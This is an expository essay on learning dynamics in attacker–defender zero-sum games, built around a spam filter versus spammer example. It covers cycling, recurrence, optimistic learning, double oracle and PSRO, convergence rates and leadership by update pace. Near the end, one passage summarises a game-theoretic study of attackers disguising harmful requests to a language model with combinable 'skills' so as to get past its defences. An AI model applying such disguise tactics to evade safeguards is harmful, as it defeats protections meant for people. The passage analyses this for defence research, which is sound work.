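*Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) compares this cycling to a mass oscillating on a spring. One player's strategy corresponds to the mass's position, the other's to its momentum, and the conserved distance to its energy. Without friction, the mass keeps swinging through its resting point without stopping.

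Close to the equilibrium, the equations reduce to those of a frictionless spring. With $a = p - p^*$ and $b = q - q^*$, they become $a' = -0.2\,b$ and $b' = 0.222\,a$. One full cycle therefore takes $2\pi/\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.222}$, or about 30 units of time, which is about 300 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1. If both players start at fifty-fifty, the spammer's use of A swings between 18% and 51%, and the filter's attention to A between 38% and 72%.

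The players keep moving partly because they remember past results. When trick A stops being the better one, its lead in the spammer's accumulated results is at its largest, and B needs a run of good results to catch up. Anagnostides and colleagues show that such memory can keep a learner from settling even without an opponent. They construct a smooth function on which follow-the-regularized-leader keeps climbing but never gets near a point where no direction leads upward, because old slopes in the running total outweigh the current one. The function is deliberately strange, however, and they prove that the gradient version does converge in finite games where all players' interests are aligned.

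### Why play returns to where it started

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* that this behaviour extends to any two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, meaning one in which both players use all their options. If both follow the regularized leader in continuous time, then from almost every starting point play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. This property is called Poincaré recurrence. The two players may use different regularizers, so neither can escape the cycle just by switching to another regularizer.

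The proof needs two facts. The first is that the motion preserves volume, provided one measures it in the right coordinates. In the spam game these are the log-odds $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $w = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, for which the equations become

$$z' = 0.5 - 0.9q, \qquad w' = 0.9p - 0.3$$

The speed of $z$ depends only on the filter's strategy, and the speed of $w$ depends only on the spammer's. In a small patch of starting points in the plane of $z$ and $w$, all points in the same horizontal row have the same $w$, so they slide sideways together, like a card in a deck pushed askew. Similarly, all points in the same column move up or down together. This sliding can stretch and bend the patch but can't change its area, so the patch can't shrink to a point, as it would if all those starting points led to the equilibrium.

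Second, play stays in a bounded region. Each option has a positive probability at an interior equilibrium, so $H$ would go to infinity if any option's probability went to zero. Since $H$ is constant, no option's probability can approach zero, and the log-odds stay bounded.

Recurrence then follows from comparing areas. If we check the moving patch at regular intervals, it always has the same area and lies inside the same bounded region. If it never overlapped an earlier position, the total area of its positions would eventually exceed the region's, so two positions must overlap. If these are the third and tenth, for example, running the motion backwards by three intervals shows that the seventh position overlaps the original patch. Some points have therefore returned to the patch they started from. The same argument works for arbitrarily small patches, so almost every point returns close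 to where it started.

The theorem allows the return to take a very long time. With two options each, play follows a closed curve with a regular period. With twenty options each, there are 38 log-odds, and a patch a tenth as wide as the region in every direction has $10^{-38}$ of its volume. The counting argument then guarantees a return only within about $10^{38}$ looks.

Players whose strategies recur can still be learning well by the usual standard, which is low regret. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that each player's average regret falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the elapsed time, whatever the opponent does. We therefore can't use low regret to distinguish a game that settles from one that cycles. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024) comment in *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* that "it is debatable if the players have learned anything at all".

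If the equilibrium leaves some options unused, the players eventually stop using them and keep cycling among the rest. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) illustrates this with Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one wins if they match. If one player also has a third option that the equilibrium doesn't use, play drifts towards a cycle between heads and tails. Play comes to rest only if the game has a single equilibrium and nobody randomises in it. The spam game would meet this condition if trick A took so much extra work that the spammer abandoned it.

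The 2017 theorem assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss, which is only roughly true of spam. Legacci and colleagues extend it to harmonic games, which can have any number of players and in which a move that attracts one player gives another a reason to move away. The theorem also assumes that payoffs stay fixed, but in spam they vary with the season. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021), Fiez, Sim and colleagues prove that recurrence still holds if the payoffs change periodically and the equilibrium stays the same, but can fail if either condition is not met. A yearly Christmas surge might meet the first condition, but a new spamming trick would probably violate both.

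### Real steps spiral outward

Filters and spammers change in discrete steps, which makes the cycling worse. In continuous time, the players always move along the tangent of their curve, so they stay on it. A discrete step, however short, follows the tangent in a straight line and ends slightly outside the curve. The next step starts from there and ends further out.

Legacci and colleagues work this out for gradient descent in Matching Pennies. When both players update at once with learning rate $\eta$, half the squared distance from equilibrium, $D_n$, grows by a fixed factor per round:

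$$D_{n+1} = (1 + 16\eta^2)\, D_n$$

At $\eta = 0.1$ it doubles about every five rounds. Once the probabilities reach 0 or 1, the players cycle through best responses forever, which is the loop the cautious method was meant to avoid.

In the spam game, multiplicative weights spirals outward more slowly. Each turn widens a small cycle by about 7% at $\eta = 0.1$ and nearly doubles its width at $\eta = 1$. Halving a small learning rate halves the widening per turn and makes each turn take twice as long, but the cycle widens at any learning rate.

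In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved that players using multiplicative weights move away from equilibrium in every zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. The relative entropy from equilibrium to the players' strategies is constant in continuous time and can't fall in discrete time. They found the same movement away from equilibrium when players use different learning rates, reduce those rates over time, or use other regularizers.

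Cheung's *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* independently reaches the result for multiplicative weights. It also shows that, after some point, at least one option always has a tiny probability. But if the learning rates are small enough and the game has only one equilibrium, the same option cannot stay rare forever. At least two of the probabilities fall below any given threshold and recover above a fixed level infinitely often. This happens because removing an option changes the value of the game, and the change would eventually show in the players' long-run payoffs. For a defender, this means that a trick that has almost disappeared from the mail may return. The spammer may have dropped it only because the filter was checking for it, and will have reason to use it again once the filter stops.

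The outward spiral depends on both players updating their strategies at the same time. *Finite Regret and Cycles* shows that if they take turns instead, each responding to the other's latest strategy, gradient descent cycles at a roughly constant distance from equilibrium.

*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) covers learners that take turns, but it assumes strategies have no upper or lower limits, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Still, taking turns is closer to what filters and spammers do than moving simultaneously, so their cycles may widen more slowly than the formulas for simultaneous moves suggest.

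Noise also pushes the players away from equilibrium. A spammer who tests a trick on a few hundred messages gets a slightly wrong estimate of how well it works each time. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) adds random errors to a simple continuous-time game whose players would otherwise circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. The average squared distance then grows in proportion to time and to the variance of the noise. Play may drift back towards the equilibrium, but the average time this takes is infinite. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) finds that with any amount of noise, every player comes close to using a single option within finite time, and does so repeatedly. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reports the same tendency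 towards extremes when the players learn from randomly drawn actions.

### Today's filter and the average filter

Textbooks nevertheless say that no-regret learners "converge" to equilibrium in zero-sum games. They mean that the average of all strategies played so far (the time average) converges, not the strategy being played now (the last iterate).

The average comes out right because, in continuous time, each full cycle returns the log-odds of trick A to their starting value. The push on them, $0.5 - 0.9q$, must therefore average zero over the cycle, so $q$ averages 5/9. In the same way, $p$ averages 1/3, and the share delivered averages exactly 11/30.

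A more general argument uses only regret. Write $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ for the average strategies, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the average regrets of spammer and defender. Adding the two definitions of regret cancels the share actually delivered and leaves

$$\max_p u(p, \bar q) - \min_q u(\bar p, q) = r_1 + r_2$$

The value of the game lies between the two terms on the left. If both regrets go to zero, each average strategy comes to guarantee that value, as an equilibrium strategy does. In the loop of pure best responses, the sum of the regrets stays at 0.1, so the averages never reach equilibrium. Both sides use A half the time, instead of at the equilibrium frequencies of 1/3 and 5/9.

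The averages can converge even while play spirals outward. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) studied gradient descent with a fixed learning rate in games with two options each. After a finite number of rounds, at least one player is always using a single option, yet the time averages converge to the exact equilibrium. Each turn of the spiral adds about the same regret but takes longer than the last by a roughly constant number of rounds. In $T$ rounds the players therefore complete only about $\sqrt{T}$ turns, so total regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and regret per round shrinks to zero.

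Those lengthening turns hurt people reading mail because the filter spends longer and longer stretches on the wrong trick. How much spam reaches them at any moment depends on the two sides' current strategies (the last iterate), not on the average over time. Suppose the spammer starts at 90% trick A while the filter gives A only 10% of its attention. In continuous time, 60% of the spam gets through at first. Later in the same cycle, the spammer is at 90% again but the filter has reached 95%, and only 17% gets through. A yearly report would give the average of 37%, the same figure as for a filter that had stayed at equilibrium all year. If a single successful swindle does the harm, a victim's risk depends heavily on which week the message arrived.

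In principle, a defender could deploy the average strategy by keeping every past version of the filter and choosing one at random for each message. In practice, a retrained filter usually replaces its predecessor. When payoffs change with the season, the average strategies can also miss the equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues construct games where this happens even though the equilibrium stays fixed, but in two-player games the average payoffs still match those at equilibrium. Some learning rules damp the cycle, and the next section covers them.

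### Adversarial training as a best-response loop

The same chase can happen when a defender trains against a simulated attacker. Adversarial training is a standard way to make a classifier withstand small, deliberate changes to its inputs. The defender finds the changes to the training examples that hurt the current model most, retrains the model on the changed examples, and repeats. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) treat this as a zero-sum game in which the attacker and defender alternate best responses, and prove that the process may never converge, even for a linear classifier.

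In their model each example has a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and a list of features. Feature $x_i$ has the average value $y\mu_i$, so it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other, and the features are independent once the label is known. The classifier predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. The attacker may shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, and the defender chooses the weights $w$ to minimize

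$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, 1 - y\, w\cdot(x + \delta))\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's shift. The first term penalizes examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the second keeps the weights small. The attacker's best response is to push each feature by the full $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight.

A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$, so the attacker can push its average to zero or beyond. Suppose $\mu_i = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker lowers its average for the positive class from 0.01 to −0.01, and retraining then gives it a negative weight. The attacker switches to raising the original average, from 0.01 to 0.03, and the next model gives the feature a positive weight again. If there are enough non-robust features and the penalty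 on large weights is strong enough, the classifier keeps relying on these features and the weights never settle.

The game does have an equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives non-robust features no weight. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly $\mu_i$, so that its average is zero and it carries no signal the model can use. The worst-case attack shifts the feature further, past zero, so that it correlates with the wrong label, and a model that retrains on it can still use that correlation.

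To reach this classifier, the defender can put the attacker's best response into the training objective from the start:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\, 1 - y\, w \cdot x + \varepsilon \textstyle\sum_i |w_i|\big)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training. The defender now evaluates each candidate model against the attack it would provoke, instead of fitting the last attack, as when the defender commits first in a Stackelberg game. Each unit of weight on a feature adds at most $|\mu_i|$ to the margin on average, and the attack can subtract up to $\varepsilon$, so a non-robust feature isn't worth using.

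They tested both methods on artificial data with one robust feature, which matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust features with the values used above. The alternating method produced a model that classified every test example correctly without the attack and none correctly under it. The other method's model was 70% accurate with or without the attack, which is the most the robust feature allows.

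They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. After ten rounds, the model from optimal adversarial training classified about 80% of attacked images correctly, compared with about 20% for the model from the alternating method. The gap depended largely on how many times the defender adjusted the weights each round. With one adjustment, the two methods did about equally well. With a second, the alternating method lost about ten percentage points of accuracy, and it lost more with a third, because each extra adjustment brought the model closer to a full best response to an attack that was about to change.

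The remedy requires a formula for the worst attack, which exists for linear models but not for neural networks. People training neural networks have to search for attacks against the current model instead. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to adapt the remedy to neural networks.

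## When learning settles at an equilibrium

Balcan and colleagues stopped the cycle in adversarial training by having the defender plan for the attack that each candidate model would provoke. This requires a formula for the worst attack. Other methods don't need the formula and instead change how each side learns, so that both the current strategies and their averages approach equilibrium.

The usual measure of progress is the gap, the sum of what the two sides could each gain by switching alone:

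$$\text{Gap}(p,q) = \max_{p'} u(p',q) - \min_{q'} u(p,q')$$

The gap is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Suppose both sides in the two-trick spam game play fifty-fifty. The spammer could then deliver 40% of the spam by using only trick A, and the defender could hold delivery to 30% by setting the filter to A, so the gap is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. If a pair of mixtures has gap $g$, the defender's mixture lets through at most the value of the game plus $g$ on average, whichever trick the spammer uses.

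### Looking one step ahead

An optimistic learner adds to its accumulated results a guess at the next round's payoffs, namely that they will equal the last round's. For multiplicative weights, as Cai, Luo and colleagues explain in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), this means counting the latest payoff twice:

$$x_i(t+1) \propto \exp\Big(\eta\Big[\sum_{s=1}^{t} u_i(s) + u_i(t)\Big]\Big)$$

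One round later the true payoff replaces the guess, so the score of option $i$ changes by

$$2u_i(t) - u_i(t-1) = u_i(t) + \big[u_i(t) - u_i(t-1)\big]$$

The learner therefore reacts to both the latest payoff and its trend. A plain spammer keeps shifting towards trick A until the filter's attention to A passes 5/9, and by then uses A far too often. An optimistic spammer turns back earlier because it reacts to the fall in A's payoff as the filter moves towards A. The defender also turns back earlier, so the cycle shrinks, as friction would shrink the swings of the mass on a spring.

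Near the equilibrium of the spam game, plain learners widen the cycle, while optimistic learners narrow it by about 6% per turn at a learning rate of 0.1 and by half at a rate of 1. If only the defender is optimistic, the two effects nearly cancel, and the cycle stays almost the same width.

*Training GANs with Optimism* (2017), a paper on pairs of neural networks that train against each other, proves convergence for the gradient version. With $M$ for the payoff table, the minimizing player's strategy follows

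$$x_t = x_{t-1} - 2\eta M y_{t-1} + \eta M y_{t-2}$$

The last term undoes part of the previous step. According to *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (2022), this brings the strategy back towards the centre. In the 2017 proof, however, strategies can be any size, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

In the older extra-gradient method, each side takes a trial step, observes the payoffs there, goes back, and uses those payoffs for the real step. This needs two rounds of feedback per update, as Fiegel, Menard and colleagues point out in *The Harder Path* (2025), while optimism reuses the previous round's feedback. The extra-gradient method also needs the spammer to take part in the trial steps.

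Damping doesn't guarantee fast convergence. Cai and colleagues report that if both sides see the payoff of every option, the gap under optimistic gradient steps shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$. Optimistic multiplicative weights looks similar but can be arbitrarily slow in some games.

### A bonus for mixing, and playing the average

A learner can also create friction directly, by adding to its payoffs a small bonus for spreading its probability evenly. The regularizer in follow-the-regularized-leader counts for less and less as results accumulate, but this bonus applies afresh every round. If its size is $\tau$, the log-odds $z$ of trick A in the spam game follow

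$$z' = 0.5 - 0.9q - \tau z$$

The last term makes the spammer gradually forget old results, which are what carry play past the equilibrium.

The bonus also moves the resting point. With $\tau = 0.1$, the spammer settles at 38% trick A and the filter at 61% attention to A, leaving a gap of about 0.036. With $\tau = 0.01$, the gap is only about 0.003, but the friction is ten times weaker. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) therefore shrinks the bonus as play goes on. Its bonus is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities, which drops sharply when any probability nears zero and so discourages very small probabilities. That helps under bandit feedback, because the learner divides the result of a rarely used option by the small probability of using it, and one lucky delivery could otherwise throw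 the estimate far off.

Another way is to use the running average as the actual strategy. The players then see payoffs against each other's averages, but the learning rule requires payoffs against each other's latest choices. Cai and colleagues recover these payoffs by subtraction, which works because payoffs are linear. If trick B delivers 35.0% against the average of nine filter settings and 35.6% against the average of ten, then it would deliver $10 \times 35.6 - 9 \times 35.0 = 41\%$ against the tenth setting alone. The subtraction also multiplies measurement errors about tenfold, and more in later rounds, so it suits exact payoffs better than bandit feedback. Averaging is also simple only for lists of probabilities, and it is unclear how to average strategies that are neural networks.

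### Keeping a population of past opponents

A defender can keep the old opponents themselves and train against a mixture of them. Double oracle is the classic method of this kind, and Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Fill in a table with the payoff of every pairing of the attacks and defences found so far.
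2. Solve this small game for its equilibrium mixtures.
3. For each side, search all possible strategies for the best response to the other side's mixture.
4. Stop if the gap is below a chosen tolerance. Otherwise add the new strategies to the table and repeat.

In the spam game, suppose the table starts with only trick A and a filter on A, a pairing that delivers 0.1 of the spam. The spammer's best response is trick B, and the defender has nothing better than the filter on A. Once trick B is added to the table, the equilibrium is trick B against the filter on A, which delivers 0.5. The defender then adds a filter on B. With all four pairings in the table, the equilibrium is a mixture that delivers 11/30. Neither player has a response that improves on it, so the procedure stops.

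With a finite number of strategies, the method always stops, because each pass either ends the process or adds a new strategy. But it may have to add all of them. Zhang and Sandholm describe a game in which two players each name a number, and the higher number scores 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. The best response to the numbers added so far is never more than one above the highest, so the method can move up only one number per pass. Twenty yes-or-no choices can encode about a million numbers, so a game with only that many choices can take about a million passes. In practice, they report, tens or hundreds of passes are usually enough, even in games far too large to list.

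*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduces policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which follow the same steps, except that each new strategy is a neural network that learns by trial and error against the current mixture. If the mixture contains only the latest opponent, PSRO becomes the best-response chase. If it weights all past opponents equally, PSRO becomes fictitious play, and if it is the equilibrium mixture, PSRO becomes double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a strategy trained only against the equilibrium mixture may do badly against opponents outside it, so they keep every past opponent in the mixture with a small probability. For a filter, that would mean continuing to train on tricks that spammers have given up.

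Security researchers have applied PSRO to simulated networks. *PoolFlip* (2025) reports that defenders trained with PSRO responded successfully to an extended set of evolving attackers. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, point out that double oracle's guarantee requires exact best responses, which are infeasible to compute in a large network. So when PSRO stops, training has found no improvement, but a better attack may still exist.

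Filling in the payoff table also takes a lot of computation, because each entry requires many simulator runs and fifty strategies a side make 2,500 entries. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) simulates the entries that seem to matter and predicts the rest. It proves that once every strategy has a simulated payoff against each strategy in the opponent's equilibrium mixture, errors in the other entries can't affect either side's regret. If each mixture contains three strategies, only 291 of the 2,500 entries need to be simulated. Those entries aren't known in advance, so the method keeps re-estimating the equilibrium to choose which ones to simulate, and also picks some at random.

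### How many rounds it takes

Someone with a simulator can play both sides as many times as they like, but two real opponents under bandit feedback learn from only one noisy result per round. Researchers worked out how fast such opponents can settle at an equilibrium only in 2025 and 2026. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games ...* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the best possible rates. The round counts below follow from those rates, ignoring constants.

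| What approaches equilibrium | Gap after $t$ rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all strategies so far | $t^{-1/2}$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| Current strategies, in expectation | $t^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Current strategies, with high probability | $t^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

In 2023, the best high-probability convergence rate was $t^{-1/8}$, which means 100 million rounds to reach a gap to equilibrium of 0.1. Cai and colleagues reduced that to 100,000 rounds in 2025. The same year, Fiegel and colleagues proved that no method can converge faster than $t^{-1/4}$, and their 2026 method achieves that rate at every round, up to logarithmic factors.

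The constants can be large. In *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026), Zhang works out from the 2026 proof that the guaranteed gap grows with the square of the number of options. The number of rounds needed therefore grows with the eighth power of the number of options, which is a factor of 256 for two options. The table shows how the difficulty scales, but it doesn't predict how a particular filter will perform.

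Most of the difficulty comes from the fact that an opponent near equilibrium gives a learner little to learn from. Fiegel and colleagues (2025) prove their limit with a small game, which one can recast as two filters against two tricks. The share of spam that gets through depends on an unknown number $\varepsilon$ between $-1/12$ and $1/12$:

| | Trick 1 | Trick 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | $2/3 - \varepsilon$ | $1/3 + \varepsilon$ |
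| Filter 2 | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

The defender should use filter 1 two-thirds of the time if $\varepsilon = 1/12$ and two-fifths of the time if $\varepsilon = -1/12$. At equilibrium, the attacker uses each trick half the time in both cases, and both filters then let through exactly half the spam, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. A defender who sees only how much spam got through therefore learns nothing about which mixture is right.

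If the attacker always uses trick 1, filter 1 lets through 58% in one case and 75% in the other, and the defender can soon tell the two cases apart. If the attacker uses it 60% of the time, the figures are 52% and 55%. That difference is a fifth as large, so the defender needs about 25 times as many observations.

The two slower rates follow from how much experimenting the guarantee allows. If both sides experiment freely in a fraction $f$ of the rounds and otherwise play their best current estimate, the experiments add about $f$ to the expected gap. After $t$ rounds, the $ft$ experimental results locate the equilibrium to within about $1/\sqrt{ft}$. The two errors are equal when $f = t^{-1/3}$, so the expected gap shrinks like $t^{-1/3}$. Under the high-probability guarantee, neither side may ever play far from equilibrium, even in a rare experiment. If both stay within $\varepsilon$ of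 equilibrium and must detect a difference of size $\varepsilon$ in the payoffs, the signal in each round is about $\varepsilon^2$. Detecting it takes about $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds, so the gap shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$.

One method in *The Harder Path* alternates between experimenting and playing the best estimate, but it uses a shared random draw so that both players experiment in the same rounds. An attacker and a defender would be unlikely to arrange such a draw.

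### What seeing the opponent's moves changes

If the defender in the last example could sort the spam by trick, it would see whether filter 1 lets through 58% or 75% of the messages that use trick 1, and the attacker's even mixture would no longer hide anything. Hait and colleagues prove that when both sides see each other's moves as well as the result, the current strategies can approach equilibrium at the faster rate of $t^{-1/2}$, with high probability. The number of strategy changes in their method grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, which would suit a defender who retrains rarely.

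Its guarantee weakens quickly as the number of options grows. When each side has ten options, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about a million rounds, ignoring constant factors. Zhang reduces this to about a thousand and proves that no method can do fundamentally better.

In spam filtering, the defender can work out which trick a labelled message used, but the spammer usually can't tell which version of the filter handled it. The faster rate requires each side to observe the other's choice, so it doesn't directly apply here.

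### Conditions that real systems break

These results assume that each side chooses from a fixed set of moves, while real attackers also invent new ones. They also assume that payoffs stay the same while both sides learn. 10,000 rounds may pass in minutes if each round is one message, but they take 27 years if each round is one nightly retraining. With nightly retraining, even the 100 rounds for an average strategy take more than three months. A Christmas surge or a new scam would change the payoffs well before that.

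*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) reaches a convergence rate of $t^{-1/4}$ in games whose state changes with play, such as a network in which machines become infected and recover. The result assumes that every state stays reachable however the two sides play. An attack that permanently destroys a machine violates this assumption.

Both sides must also run a suitable algorithm. The 2026 theorem of Fiegel and colleagues assumes that both players use their method, but a spammer has no reason to choose a method just because it makes the game settle. A defender facing an uncooperative opponent can still aim to lose no more than the value of the game. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives a method whose total shortfall from that value after $T$ rounds grows only like $\log^2 T$ against any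 opponent, if the learner sees the opponent's moves. If the learner can't see them, no method can guarantee a shortfall that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. This kind of guarantee is arguably more useful to a defender than a proof that play settles, since it limits the damage whether or not play does.

Finally, the defender has to be willing to randomize. Most operators deploy one filter at a time, and it is hard to explain to customers why a filter blocked a newsletter on Monday and passed an identical one on Tuesday. In the two-trick game, a defender who refuses to randomize lets through 50% of spam instead of 37%.

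### A settled game can still be a losing one

An equilibrium is robust if the defender's loss stays bounded whichever available moves the attacker makes. In a zero-sum game every equilibrium is robust, and the bound is the value of the game. In other games the bound can be higher than the defender's loss at equilibrium. When trick A took the spammer extra work, the equilibrium filter checked for A only 4/9 of the time, and 37% of the spam got through. An attacker who doesn't mind the extra work could use A every time against that filter and get 43% through. A filter that checks for A 5/9 of the time limits both kinds of attacker to 37%. The defender therefore gets a better guarantee by planning for the worst case than by relying on what the attacker seems to want.

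Even a firm bound on the attacker's success rate may be too high. If a filter lets through 37% of spam, the nuisance grows with the amount sent. But if one success is enough to do the harm, and each attempt independently has a 37% chance, an attacker has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, study a game that settles at a much worse level. Their attacker wants a language model's help with some harmful purpose and hides it using one of a set of skills, meaning ways of disguising a request. The defender divides a limited effort $c$ among all pairs of purpose $i$ and skill $s$, and the effort $r_{i,s}$ on a pair is the probability of catching it. For each purpose the attacker picks the least protected skill. With $p(i)$ for how common a purpose is, the attack success rate is

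$$J = 1 - \sum_i p(i)\, \min_s r_{i,s}$$

Only the weakest skill counts, so to raise protection for one purpose the defender must raise it for every skill equally. The best use of a small budget is to spend all of it on the most common purpose, spread evenly over the set of skills $S$:

$$J^* = 1 - \frac{c}{|S|}\, \max_i p(i)$$

They compared this prediction with a simulated deployment that had six purposes, 30 skills, a budget of 10 and 12,000 updates. The defender started from a random division of effort and adjusted it in small steps. The attack success rate fell steadily towards the predicted value, and the defender's final division of effort matched the formula.

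With these settings, full protection for one purpose would require a budget of 30, so a budget of 10 stops a third of the attempts at the most common purpose and none of the attempts at other purposes. At equilibrium, at least two-thirds of all attempts succeed, and 94% succeed if all six purposes are equally common.

The simulation is also an easy case for convergence. The attacker best-responds exactly at every step and only the defender learns gradually, so the defender is maximizing a fixed function with no suboptimal local maxima. The simulation confirms the formula but doesn't test whether two gradual learners would settle at an equilibrium.

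These low figures depend on the assumption that effort against one skill gives no protection against any other. If attackers can combine two of the 30 skills, there are 435 pairs to cover, and the same budget stops at most 2.3% of attempts. Wu and colleagues also consider a more realistic variant, in which protection against one skill partly carries over to others. In this variant, the model's answers also become less useful as an attacker adds disguises, which limits how many the attacker would combine.

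In another scenario, the defender misleads the attacker about which skill is weakest. The defender then has to guard only one skill per purpose, so a budget of 10 is more than enough for all six purposes, and the attacker's predicted success rate drops to zero. This works only if the attacker keeps trusting the false signals, even though the attacks they encourage never produce anything useful.

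## Who adapts faster and who can be led

Most of the results on cycling and settling assume that both sides update at the same pace. Real filters and spammers update at different paces, and in the two-trick spam game we can calculate what the slower side loses.

### What speed is worth

Suppose each side always best-responds to what the other is doing, but takes some time to do it. As before, 0.5 or 0.7 of the spam gets through just after the spammer adapts, and 0.1 or 0.2 just after the filter does. Let $f$ be the fraction of the time in which the spammer is the up-to-date side. If the spammer spends equally long on each trick, the average share delivered is

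$$0.6f + 0.15(1-f) = 0.15 + 0.45f$$

This equals the value of the game, 11/30, when $f$ is about 0.48, and the defender does better than at equilibrium only if $f$ is lower.

The fraction $f$ depends on the ratio of two delays. If the filter takes time $d_F$ to adapt to a new trick and the spammer takes $d_S$ to adapt to a new filter, then $f = d_F/(d_F + d_S)$.

| Filter's delay | Spammer's delay | $f$ | Average share delivered |
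|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 days | 0.125 | 0.21 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 7 days | 1 day | 0.875 | 0.54 |

If both sides adapt twice as fast, the average stays the same. A defender who takes more than 3.5 times as long as the spammer to adapt would do better to stop retraining, because a filter left on A never lets through more than 0.5.

A slow defender can also play its equilibrium mixture, which keeps delivery at or below 11/30 however fast the spammer reacts. A slow spammer can likewise play its own equilibrium mixture, which keeps delivery at or above 11/30 however often the defender retrains. Reacting faster therefore helps in this game only when the opponent is predictable.

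### Slow updating as commitment

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that who leads in a Stackelberg game depends on how often each side updates relative to the other. Strategic classification is the study of people who adapt to a decision rule, such as loan applicants who open extra credit cards to raise their credit scores. Earlier work assumed that the decision-maker leads and that people respond immediately. In Zrnic and colleagues' model, both sides learn, and in each epoch the slower side updates once while the faster side updates many times.

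If the faster side updates often enough, it reaches its best response well before the slower side moves again. The slower side's results then depend on how the faster side reacts to its move, and hardly at all on what the faster side was doing before. The slower side is in effect the leader, even though nobody has announced a commitment. Zrnic and colleagues prove that if the slower side takes these reactions into account as it learns, play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads. The proofs assume smooth losses, unique best responses and a large enough difference in how often the two sides update.

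Their running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write against that filter. If the owner retrains it every couple of hours and the spammers adapt once a week, the spammers should write against the filter that retraining on their new messages will produce. In the two-trick game, a spammer who adapted weekly and kept writing against the old filter would get about 15.5% of the spam through. One who anticipated the retraining would stay with trick B and get nearly 20% through, and one who mixed the tricks would get 37% through.

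Both sides can be better off when the people being classified lead. Suppose a lender predicts repayment from one feature whose true weight is 1, and applicants can inflate the feature by up to 2. If the lender leads, applicants take the weight as given and inflate by the full 2. The lender's best weight is then $1/(1+2^2) = 0.2$, which raises the applicants' predictions by 0.4 and adds 0.4 to the lender's loss. If the applicants lead, they anticipate that the lender will give an inflated feature less weight, so they inflate by only 1. The lender then sets the weight at 0.5, which raises the applicants' predictions by 0.5 and adds only 0.25 to the lender's loss. This result depends on treating the applicants as a single player. One applicant among thousands would still gain by inflating the full 2, since a single application barely moves the weight.

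Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for a classifier where only people in the unwanted class disguise themselves, a setting closer to spam. In simulations, both sides did clearly better when the disguisers led, provided the disguise budget was large and at least half the people were in the unwanted class. With a smaller budget, or with only a tenth of the people in that class, who led made no difference in the long run.

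The link between pace and leadership carries over to hostile attackers, but the mutual benefit carries over only if the attacker's gain isn't simply the defender's loss. In a zero-sum game, two sides can't both gain from swapping roles. Following is never worse there, because

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) \le \min_y \max_x u(x,y)$$

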